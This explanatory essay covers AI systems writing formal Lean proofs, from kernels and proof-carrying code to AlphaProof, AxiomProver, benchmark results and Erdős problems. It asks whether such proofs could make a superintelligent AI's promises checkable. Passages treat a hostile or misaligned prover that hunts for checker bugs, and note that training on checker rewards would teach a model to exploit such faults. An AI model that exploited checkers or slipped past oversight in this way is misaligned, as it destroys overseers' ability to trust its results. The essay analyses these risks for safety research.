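# What AI-generated formal proofs show about checking superhuman reasoning

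## Formal proofs, proof checkers and the argument from them

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so exact that a computer program can check each step against fixed rules of inference. Mathematicians and programmers write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that holds definitions, statements and proofs in one formal language and checks them. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived an early one, Automath, in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first theorem prover that actually worked. For decades, people wrote nearly all formal proofs. By 2020 an AI system could write formal proofs of many theorems that people had already proved. In 2024 AI systems reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and by 2026 they were writing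 formal proofs for previously unsolved problems.

Some people hope that proof checking could also help humans trust an AI system far more capable than they are. People who made an agreement with such a system could not judge its promises by studying how it works, but they might ask it for a formal proof that it will keep those promises and check the proof with a small program. This hope rests on several separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

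Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. De Moura points out in a talk on Lean that every AI system that had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs used it. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, supplies results that later proofs can build on. In June 2026, Lean's developers counted more than 270,000 theorems in it, from over 750 contributors.

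### A small proof in Lean

Take a fact from school algebra: the square of an odd number is odd. An odd number n has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Squaring it gives n·n = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is again twice a whole number plus one. De Moura uses this theorem to introduce Lean. A version that draws on Mathlib runs:

```lean
import Mathlib

def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

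theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  exists 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The `def` line defines n as odd if there is a k with n = 2k + 1. The `theorem` line is the formal statement that, for any natural number n, if n is odd, then n·n is odd. Everything after `by` is the proof, a list of commands called tactics. `intro` splits the assumption into the number k and the equation h. `exists` supplies 2k² + 2k as the number that the conclusion requires. `rw` replaces n with 2k + 1, which leaves the equation (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. `ring`, a Mathlib procedure for algebraic identities, proves this equation.

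These tactics build a proof term, a single expression in a minimal language. Only this term reaches the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a finished proof follows from the axioms. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In this example, the proof term is a function. Its inputs are a number n and evidence that n is odd, which consists of a number k and a proof that n = 2k + 1. Its output is the number 2k² + 2k and a proof that n·n = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

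The kernel's procedure, as ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, starts with some housekeeping: the theorem's name must be new and its statement well formed. Then the kernel works out the type of the proof term from its parts and compares it with the statement. If the two agree, the kernel accepts the theorem. De Moura also shows a failure. He claims that 3 is odd and offers 2 as the number k, which would require 3 = 2·2 + 1, and Lean rejects the attempt on the spot. (The right k is 1.)

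A proof that Lean accepts establishes its theorem only relative to axioms, the statements that Lean takes as given. Roughly, the three standard axioms let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, merge objects that some relation connects, and pick an element from any nonempty collection. Users can declare more, but Lean's developers urge caution in the manual chapter *Axioms*, because a false axiom undermines whatever rests on it. The extreme case is `sorry`, a placeholder for a gap that the author will fill later. It uses an axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, can prove anything. Koomullil (2026) points out in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* that a program that gave `sorry` for every required proof would satisfy the kernel. A proper check therefore includes reading the list of axioms behind the theorem, which Lean prints on request.

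The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to establish its theorem: the kernel, the axioms, the checking tools and the machine they run on. ammkrn passes on a list from Mario Carneiro, a Lean contributor, of what a user has to trust. Trusting a proof means relying on the soundness of Lean's logic, a correct checker, and hardware and an operating system that did not fail. Running a program after proving a theorem about it means relying on more, including the compilers that turn the program into machine instructions. This matters for any promise about conduct, because a theorem about a program does not by itself guarantee how the program will behave on a real computer.

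### Why the author of a proof does not matter

Checking a formal proof does not require trusting its author. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains why. He distinguishes the proof document, the script of tactics, from the proof object, the low-level construction that the script produces. By Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, which he quotes, a proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can independently check its proof objects. A person who "absolutely distrusts the supplied proof" can write that program and then needs to trust only the program and the logic.

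How a proof was produced doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts it. The same proof term would get the same result whether it came from a student, a lucky guess, a month of blind search or a hostile superintelligence.

Not every proof assistant keeps a proof that can be checked elsewhere. In the 1970s Robin Milner, short of computer memory, designed Edinburgh LCF to discard the steps of a proof and keep only the theorem. The structure of the software guarantees that only valid inference can create a theorem, but a sceptic has to trust that software because it leaves no certificate to check independently. Lean keeps its proof terms and can export them. Several programmers have written other kernels for it, including nanoda and lean4lean. ammkrn thinks writing one takes more than an afternoon but is well within an amateur's ability. Kernels have bugs like other programs, and if two independent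 kernels disagree, at least one has a fault that its own tests may have missed.

George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same principle to computer security. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system that must run a program from an untrusted source inside its own core. (This core is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In their method, called proof-carrying code, the receiver publishes a safety policy. A fixed procedure goes through the program from the last instruction to the first and computes a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that no instruction breaks the policy. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The receiver recomputes the formula, checks the proof against it and, if the check succeeds, runs the program with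 no further monitoring.

One of their examples concerns a table in which each user has an entry of two memory words, a tag and a data word. The system hands the user's program the address r of its own entry. The program may read both words, but it may write the data word, which lies 8 bytes further on, only if the tag is not zero:

read(r) ∧ read(r + 8) ∧ (tag(r) ≠ 0 → write(r + 8))

The program may assume only these permissions, and the proof must show that they cover every read and write the program can perform.

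Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic, written in hand-tuned machine code. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. The filters then ran faster than filters made safe by other techniques. If an attacker alters the code, it usually fails the check, and if it passes, it is still safe. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the receiver has to trust only the simple checking program and the soundness of the policy. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system that keeps the trusted code under 2,700 lines.

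The packet filters had no loops, though, and the policy covered only which memory addresses a program may access. A greater difficulty, which Necula and Lee acknowledged, was that they had no automatic way to produce proofs for programs in general.

### Promises from a system that people cannot read

If AI systems can write the proofs, the old obstacle shrinks and much larger promises may become possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an act by which an actor binds itself to a course of action, so that backing out becomes either impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through; international treaties are one of the paper's examples. People can sue or retaliate when another person breaks a commitment, but they might be unable to penalize a system far more capable than they are, or even to notice the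 breach. A proof that the system cannot back out would satisfy the definition without relying on penalties.

No such treaty exists. There are only a few proposals for deals with AI systems, many of them meant for earlier and weaker systems, and verification is a recurring problem. *Dealmaking (AI)*, an entry in an online forum's glossary, lists among the usual assumptions that the AI system thinks people could detect a breach. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes as underrated the problem that an AI system cannot credibly promise anything people can't soon verify. It favors buying things that people can check at once, such as evidence that the system is misaligned. A promise not to take over would probably be verifiable only in retrospect. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a promise not to kill people as seemingly impossible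 to verify. With a proof, people could check the promise before relying on it.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the fullest case for this in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which extends proof-carrying code to superintelligence. In their proposal, AI systems discover the algorithms, write the program and prove that it meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must or must never do. People keep control of the specification and the checker, but never have to find or understand the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk, Tegmark describes the human share of the work as a written specification and "a little proof checker".

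Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a strong enough adversary may find that way. They are right that the proofs exist, but their argument is little help in finding them. A true safety property of a finite machine can in principle be proved by checking every state, but a machine with 300 bits of memory already has more states than the observable universe has atoms. When a long search finds no proof, the property may be false, or even its shortest proof may be too long to find.

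### The argument in five premises

The argument from formal proof to a trustworthy agreement needs five premises. Here, the prover is the AI system that searches for the proof, and an agreement term is one of the hypothetical treaty's promises that people would want proved.

1. Stronger AI systems can find formal proofs that people could not find.
2. Checking those proofs stays affordable.
3. The checker holds even against a prover that looks for its faults.
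4. The formal statement says what its human readers meant.
5. People can state the agreement terms that matter formally, and the prover can prove them of the system that actually runs.

If all five hold, people can rely on the promise without reading the system's code or following its proof.

The first two rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, while checking a finished proof is routine. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, another proof assistant, that consists of 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Each step takes little computation to check, but this doesn't show how many steps a proof about a superintelligent system would have.

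Opinion has shifted on whether proof assistants should guard against deliberate deception. In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on screen. He wrote that designing a proof assistant to guard against such people "smacks of paranoia". Lean's developers now classify AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious by default, and they list unaligned AI among the cases for their strictest checks. Even those checks rely on assumptions, for instance that no single bug affects all the checkers.

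The kernel cannot check the fourth premise, since it has no access to anyone's intentions. De Moura expects AI systems to draft specifications but considers it a human job to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the intended one. Paulson worries less about mathematics, where the definitions are mostly settled, than about the real world, where a formal definition never exactly fits the thing it describes. A LessWrong post, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, raises the problem of specification against Tegmark and Omohundro. The only source they cite on how to write specifications is a paper on autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into formal language. The post's objection is that this leaves open where one would get an AI system safe enough to trust with that task. The objection is a little unfair, since they want humans to keep control of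 specification, but they also want help from an advanced AI, which is the kind of system whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

The fifth premise requires that the terms be written down, which looks easier for some, such as a limit on communication, than for others. It also requires that the proof be about the system that actually runs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that provably safe systems will generally not be neural networks, because they think the inner workings of neural networks are too messy to verify formally. Their plan therefore involves replacing the learned system with ordinary code. Koomullil's patent work is a small example of a system that keeps a learned part. A language-processing model scores how well a product matches each element of a patent claim, and Lean certifies the calculations that follow from the scores. Koomullil compares the result to a verified calculator, which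 does the arithmetic correctly but leaves the user responsible for the figures entered.

Some of the premises also fail more visibly than others. If provers cannot find the proofs, checking takes too many resources, or nobody manages to formalise a term, people have no guarantee and know it. It is worse if the checker accepts an invalid proof, people misread the statement, or the proof is about the wrong program, since people would then believe something false because of an accepted proof.

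### What "superhuman" can mean

Reports of superhuman mathematics mix claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is about speed and volume. De Moura describes the formalisation of a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, which produced over 200,000 lines of Lean in two weeks. No human team works at that pace, but people had already proved the theorem.

A stronger claim is that an AI system has solved a problem no person has solved. Such claims vary in strength, because some problems stay open only because they have had little attention, and a proof that nobody found may be easy to follow once written down. It also matters who did what, since writing a formal proof is a separate achievement from having the idea behind it. In the example that opens de Moura's talk, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved a $1,000 prize problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and ChatGPT wrote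 the Lean proof.

The strongest claim would be that no person could understand a particular proof, however long they tried. The closest example in de Moura's talk is a proof by a human mathematician, Peter Scholze. In 2020 he asked for a formal check of a theorem of his about which he still had "small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean, and simplified it, which shows that people can check a proof they don't fully understand. But Scholze had devised the proof himself, so the example is little evidence about proofs that nobody could understand.

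The five premises depend on these three senses to different degrees. A proof about a large program may be long and dull rather than deep, so volume alone could be enough. But the treaty case assumes a system that exceeds people in all three senses.

The kernel checks the finished proof, not the reasoning that led to it. Its acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not how the prover found the proof or whether its English explanation is accurate. A system may reason badly in its notes and still produce a valid proof. Paulson wants people to be able to read formal proofs as well as check them, partly because readers can detect a wrong definition when the steps differ from what they expected. If nobody can follow the proof, people lose that safeguard and must rely on reading the statement correctly. Even a valid proof that a system will never do some particular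 thing shows nothing about its aims, or about any promise it made without a proof.

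## How AI systems find formal proofs

A prover can find a proof by any method, since the kernel checks only the finished proof. The proof state at each point in a Lean proof consists of the facts available so far and the goals that remain. Each tactic changes the state, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. A tactic may cite any result in Mathlib. Even if only ten tactics looked sensible at each step, a twenty-step proof would be one of 10²⁰ possible sequences.

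Google DeepMind's AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time and searches through the possible continuations. Most later provers are language models that write a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and try again.

### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof descends from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues apply the same idea to proof, treating tactics as moves and a finished proof as a win. A chess program can practise by playing games, but a prover needs theorems to prove, and people had written few in Lean. The team therefore adapted Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about one million problems from prose. This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's press release *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025).

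Some of the translations don't match the original problem. As lemmata points out in *alphaproof and the imo*, this does little harm in training, because the system only needed a large stock of problems in Lean, and mistranslated problems can still be used. Because some of the statements are false, AlphaProof also looks for disproofs, which get half of the attempts under the training settings.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the search. The team trained it first on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) and then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used. Given a new state, the network proposes tactics and estimates how promising the state is.

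The search then grows a tree whose nodes are proof states. AlphaZero's rule for choosing the next move, which AlphaProof adapts, is to pick the tactic a in state s with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result so far of continuing with that tactic, and P is the probability the network assigns it. N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts trials of the tactic, and c sets the balance between the two terms. A tactic scores highly if it has done well so far, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it.

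Unlike moves in board games, some proof tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and a general step. *AlphaProof Paper*, by domrigby, explains that AlphaProof therefore scores a split by its hardest goal, because a branch is useless if any one of its goals can't be proved.

When the search finds a proof and Lean accepts it, the proof becomes training material. The network learns to propose the tactics that worked, so later searches can solve harder problems. The settings that Hubert and colleagues publish also direct effort toward problems at the edge of the system's ability. A problem classed as interesting has a weight of 1, an undecided one 0.1, a fully proved one 0.001 and a disproved one zero. The first attempt at a problem gets 250 simulated continuations. Each failure raises that number by 17%, up to a cap of 16,000,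 which a problem reaches after 27 failures.

One of the resulting proofs is only two tactics long. It concerns a problem from the 2020 Olympiad, in which a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 are real numbers that add up to 1, and the task is to prove

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's first tactic cites a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. With a, b, c and d as both the numbers and their weights, the theorem gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². A good student would probably take the same first step. It then remains to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1. The second tactic calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities, to prove this with some algebraic hints.

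Other proofs look like nothing a person would write. While calculating an integral, AlphaProof splits the argument into two cases, according to whether the set of real numbers is empty. The split achieves nothing, but it is valid, so Lean accepts it.

### More computation, and the 2024 Olympiad

For the hardest targets AlphaProof goes on training after it has seen the problem. It generates related statements, up to millions of them, and learns from its attempts to prove them before it returns to the original. A variant might be a special case, say, or a slightly weaker claim. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. They report how success on past Olympiad problems rose with the amount of computation, which they measure in time on a TPU, Google's chip for AI work:

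| Computation per problem | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 13.5% | 61.3% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9% | 17.6% | 70.3% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6% | 20.3% | 75.7% |

Computation increases 360,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the success rate doesn't quite double in any subject. Even with the most computation, the prover failed to solve four in five combinatorics problems. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to prove very hard theorems by running the same prover for longer. The large gains since then have come with better models and better ways of organising their work.

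AlphaProof's best-known result came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind ran it on that year's Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a combined score of 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

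Unlike the contestants, the systems started from problems that people had translated into formal language by hand. They also had more time. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced the result on the Lean community's forum, where the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a silver medal counts if one of the problems took three days. The complaint is fair if the systems are being compared with students, but it matters much less for the argument from proof to trust, since people who needed a proof about a superintelligent system could wait three days for it. The translation by hand matters more, because somebody also has to write the statement of any theorem about an agreement.

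### Writing whole proofs and repairing them

A language model can write an entire Lean proof in one go, as it would write a short program. The first draft often fails. Lean then reports where the proof failed and which goal remains unproved, and the model uses the report to write another draft.

The theorem from the previous section, that the square of an odd number is odd, is enough to show one such cycle. A first draft might simply cite a lemma called `odd_square_of_odd`. Language models often invent plausible names, and if the library has no lemma of that name, Lean reports an unknown identifier. A second draft might try to prove the claim directly:

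```lean
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  exists 2 * k * k + k
  rw [h]
  ring
```

Here the first three tactics succeed, but `ring` fails, and Lean shows the equation that remains. Tidied up, it is

4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k² + 2k + 1.

The right side is too small by 2k. The definition of an odd number doubles the number after `exists`, so that number must be too small by k. The third draft changes 2k² + k to 2k² + 2k, and Lean accepts the proof without a person having to find the error.

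For a long proof, repair of this kind is not enough, since one bad step in a thousand lines can be hard to isolate. Provers therefore split the goal into lemmas. The Olympiad inequality above divides naturally into two:

1. aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²
2. (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1

A prover can state the lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs and use Lean to check whether they imply the theorem. If they do, the prover can work on each lemma separately. But a lemma may still be false or harder to prove than the theorem, and then the prover needs a new plan.

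Developers also use Lean's results to train models. They have a model attempt many theorems, then adjust it to make the attempts Lean accepted more likely. This reward needs no human grader, and a confident tone doesn't affect it. But the model is rewarded for anything that passes the check, so if the checking software had a fault, training would teach the model to exploit it.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, combined this kind of training with splitting goals. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) reports that the 671-billion-parameter model proved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam Competition for North American undergraduates. Goedel-Prover-V2 followed in August and proved 86 with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many. On miniF2F, an easier collection, Goedel-Prover-V2's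 score rose from 88.1% to 90.4% when it could use Lean's error messages to correct its proofs, which eliminated about a fifth of its failures.

Newer provers rely on repair far more heavily. The company Logical Intelligence built Aleph Prover mainly to prove properties of computer programs. For each Putnam problem it solved, Aleph Prover called Lean an average of 2,538 times and proved about 18 lemmas and theorems, according to the company's *Aleph prover* (2026). One problem took 37,061 calls. The average proof took a little over six hours and cost about $74, including failed attempts.

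### AxiomProver at the Putnam

The Putnam Competition of December 2025 was a more reliable test than old problems, because no model could have seen the questions beforehand. The start-up Axiom Math received them from an official proctor after each session had begun. Its AxiomProver, a group of AI agents that work together in Lean, proved eight of the twelve within the exam time and the rest in the following days. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) goes through the solutions, which give a better idea of what such a prover is like than any score.

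Problem A4 asks for the smallest k for which 2,025 real k × k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that two different matrices commute exactly when they are neighbours. (Matrices A and B commute if AB = BA.) Two of the company's mathematicians, working together, found separate constructions for circles of up to ten matrices, but no general one. AxiomProver used an idea they had missed, which was to take each matrix to be the projection onto a line through the origin in three-dimensional space. Two different projections of this kind commute exactly when their lines are perpendicular, so it is enough to find 2,025 lines that can be arranged in a circle so that two lines are perpendicular exactly when they are neighbours. Such lines exist, and the answer is k = 3.

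AxiomProver solved other problems by persistence. For B4, a problem about the entries of a matrix, one of the mathematicians had an argument that fits in a single picture, while AxiomProver wrote 1,061 lines of case analysis. Its proof of A5 took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines, although the main idea can be explained in a couple of paragraphs of English. Nearly everyone at Axiom failed to solve A6, but AxiomProver solved it with a treatment of power series that the company calls "wonderfully clunky".

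Outsiders usually have to trust companies' reports of their own benchmark results, but they can confirm a formal result more easily. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* contains all twelve proofs, from 340 to 2,054 lines long, and a command that checks them. Readers can repeat the check themselves, though they have to rely on the company for the running times.

Two other systems soon matched AxiomProver's result. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) describes an open-source system that proved all twelve using only general models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, with no special training in Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also proved all twelve, using general models and Lean's feedback. On another benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, this method raised the models' success rate from under 10% to 70%. Skill at formal proof no longer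 requires a model built for it, so future general systems will probably have the skill too, including any that people might want to bind by an agreement.

### Where the scores stand

The collection miniF2F contains 488 problems of school and Olympiad level. The best provers solved about 90% of them in 2025, and it has since stopped separating strong systems from one another. PutnamBench lasted only a little longer:

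| Date | Prover | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 |
| December 2025, earlier best | leader before Aleph | 462 of 660 |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 |

The rows for Aleph and the earlier best score come from successive versions of Logical Intelligence's own page, cited as *Aleph prover* (2025) for the first and as Logical Intelligence for the January figure. The company sent its final results to the benchmark team for verification. Aleph's perfect score includes 28 problems whose formal statements did not match the English ones. Aleph proposed corrections, which the company checked by hand and the benchmark team adopted. The archive also became easier for people without a specialised prover. G-Research's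 *The Three Horsemen* (2025) describes deliberately simple set-ups of general coding agents, the best of which found 213 proofs.

ProofBench, a harder test from the evaluation company Vals AI, takes its problems from advanced textbooks and graduate exams in subjects such as probability, algebraic geometry and set theory. Lean experts wrote the formal statements, and others reviewed them. A model gets up to 40 turns to search Mathlib and run code, and may submit one proof. As of 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) lists four systems that solved all 100 problems in its private set. Three are general models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1), and the fourth is Aleph Prover. Sonnet 5.5 took about six minutes and cost about 56 cents per problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also charts ProofBench results, but it gets them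 from Vals AI, so its chart does not independently confirm them.

Low scores on ProofBench are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% because it usually used up its 40 turns without submitting anything, but nearly all the proofs it did submit were correct. Other models spent many turns searching for a theorem that doesn't exist. Budgets also affect the highest scores. Aleph Prover missed one problem, a result in algebraic geometry about the dimension of intersections, in a first run with a limit of $75 per problem. Vals AI raised the limit to $500 at the developer's request, and Aleph proved the result for $113.

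Now that AI systems have solved all or nearly all of the problems in these collections, Lean's developers have opened another, lean-eval, for problems that are hard to formalise. AxiomProver led its leaderboard in September 2026 with 264 problems solved, according to Lean's developers. The organisers still prefer problems with a published solution.

The Olympiad has become a poor guide to formal proof because the most prominent entrants now answer in prose. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points, and people marked their solutions. OpenAI had declined an invitation to a formal version of the contest, according to remarks by its researcher Noam Brown that Willison collected on his blog. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems in Lean. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports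 that the start-up Harmonic also posted formal proofs of five, by its prover Aristotle.

Those formal results are difficult to compare because a formal statement can include the answer or leave it blank, and a prover that receives the answer has less to do. The same difficulty applies to benchmarks generally. All five non-geometry problems that year asked contestants to determine an answer and prove it correct. Joseph Myers, who had helped to mark the 2024 solutions, wrote Lean versions of the problems. Myers (2025) argued in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that developers who didn't use a shared version would deserve criticism for evading comparison. Twelve days later, Meiburg (2025) passed on the start-up's announcement in *Harmonic*, and Myers asked whether its statements had included the answers, as Harmonic's video seemed to him to suggest.

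In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores under the Olympiad's official marking. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026). An investor, Deedy Das, claimed full marks for four more systems, including Axiom Math's. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that AI agents based on Claude marked those four. All these scores came from people or language models rather than a kernel, so they are evidence of mathematical ability but don't show how well the same systems would have done in Lean.

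### Contest results and the first premise

Contest results cannot directly establish the first premise, that stronger AI systems can find formal proofs that people could not. Contest setters choose problems that they already have solutions to and that a talented student has some chance of solving in a few hours. Each problem therefore has a proof based on a short idea, even when the Lean version runs to 2,000 lines. The prover can also assume that the statement is true, or that a short list of candidate answers contains the right one. No one could guarantee this for a safety property of an unfamiliar machine.

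Old problems are also a weaker test because their solutions are in print. PutnamBench goes back to the 1960s, and its solutions may have been in a model's training data. Some provers can also look solutions up. Vals AI could not switch off Aristotle's web search and found that it had searched on 60 of the 100 problems, though it also solved every problem on which it didn't search. Results on the 2025 Putnam questions are stronger evidence than the perfect score on the archive because those questions were new.

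The contests do support the claim that AI provers are improving quickly and can handle a wide range of problems. In sixteen months the best published result on PutnamBench rose from 7% of the problems to all of them, and ordinary general models now write graduate-level proofs for less than the price of a coffee. On A6, a prover succeeded where a roomful of mathematicians, working under no great pressure, had failed. It would be surprising if this ability stopped exactly at exam difficulty. But it is hard to predict which theorems will come next, because what is hard for a person is a poor guide to what is hard for a prover. Axiom Math admits that it has no theory of what makes a problem hard for a machine. Its team had expected A3, a game between two players, and B1, a plane geometry problem, to be out of reach, but AxiomProver solved both during the exam. Yet an inequality that is obvious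 from a graph took up much of the proof of A2.

Contests also leave out a large part of the work. Axiom calls Olympiad problems "closed" because the statement is fixed and only the proof is missing, whereas a researcher also has to choose the definitions and decide what is worth proving. In most of these tests, people wrote the formal statements. They translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand, and a team at the University of Texas at Austin did the same for the Putnam archive. Google's formal versions of past Olympiad problems draw on three collections, and Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* reports that even the English copies of the same problem "frequently" contradict each other. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how AxiomProver can now write the Lean statement itself from a problem in ordinary English. This saves people the work of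 formalisation, but it means the prover also chooses the theorem that the kernel checks.

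## Open problems solved by searching for proofs in Lean

Open problems, which have no published solution, test the first premise better than contests do, as long as someone counts the failures, but often no one does. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about reports of AI mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In three studies from 2026, researchers avoided this problem by choosing a fixed list of formal statements, running provers on all of them and publishing the number solved.

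The statements come from two collections. One is a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which lists more than 1,200 questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Erdős's questions are mostly about whole numbers and graphs (networks of points joined by lines). The other collection is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database where contributors record number sequences and their guesses about them.

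### How AlphaProof Nexus works

AlphaProof Nexus is Google DeepMind's system for research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of it. Each version starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. Markers in the file show which parts the system may edit, so it can add lemmas but cannot change the theorem. If the problem is a yes-or-no question, the system fills in the answer and then has to prove it.

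In the basic version, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeatedly writes and repairs a proof. If a session ends without a complete proof, the model leaves notes in the file and a new session starts from there. Several copies run independently until one succeeds. A second version can also send lemmas to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.

The third version lets the copies build on each other's unfinished proofs. Lean can check whether a proof is complete but not which of two incomplete proofs is more promising, so a cheaper model ranks seven attempts at a time. The system turns these rankings into ratings like those of chess players and works mostly from highly rated attempts. The fourth version, which the team used for its main run, combines this approach with AlphaProof.

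One example is Erdős problem 125, which had been open since 1996. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the corresponding set for base 4. The problem is whether the sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is. Gemini answered no and drafted a proof with several gaps. AlphaProof filled the easy gaps but could not prove the lemma that contained the main difficulty. Gemini then split this lemma into smaller ones, which AlphaProof proved.

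The finished argument isn't hard to follow. Some powers 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ lie very close together, near a common value M. The last k digits of a number in A contribute at most about M/2 to its value, and the last m digits of a number in B contribute at most about M/3. So every sum is roughly a multiple of M plus a remainder of at most 5M/6, and about a sixth of the possible remainders never occur. The multiplier of M is itself the sum of a number in A and a number in B. The share of numbers below M·N that are such sums is therefore at most about five-sixths of the share below N, though the proof uses the safer figure of 0.99. Repeating the step at ever larger scales pushes the share toward zero.

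### Nine Erdős statements out of 353

The team ran the full version on all 353 Erdős statements available in a public Lean collection in early February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 sessions each. It solved nine. According to Aarhus University, where one of the project's mathematicians works, the system ran for hours or days without human help. Each success cost a few hundred dollars, excluding the cost of the 344 failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was itself a significant expense.

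Adamczewski and Bloom count the nine statements as seven problems, because two of the problems appear in two parts each. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The resolution of a fifth depended on how one reads the word "density". Bloom's site still lists the other two as open, because the system proved only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

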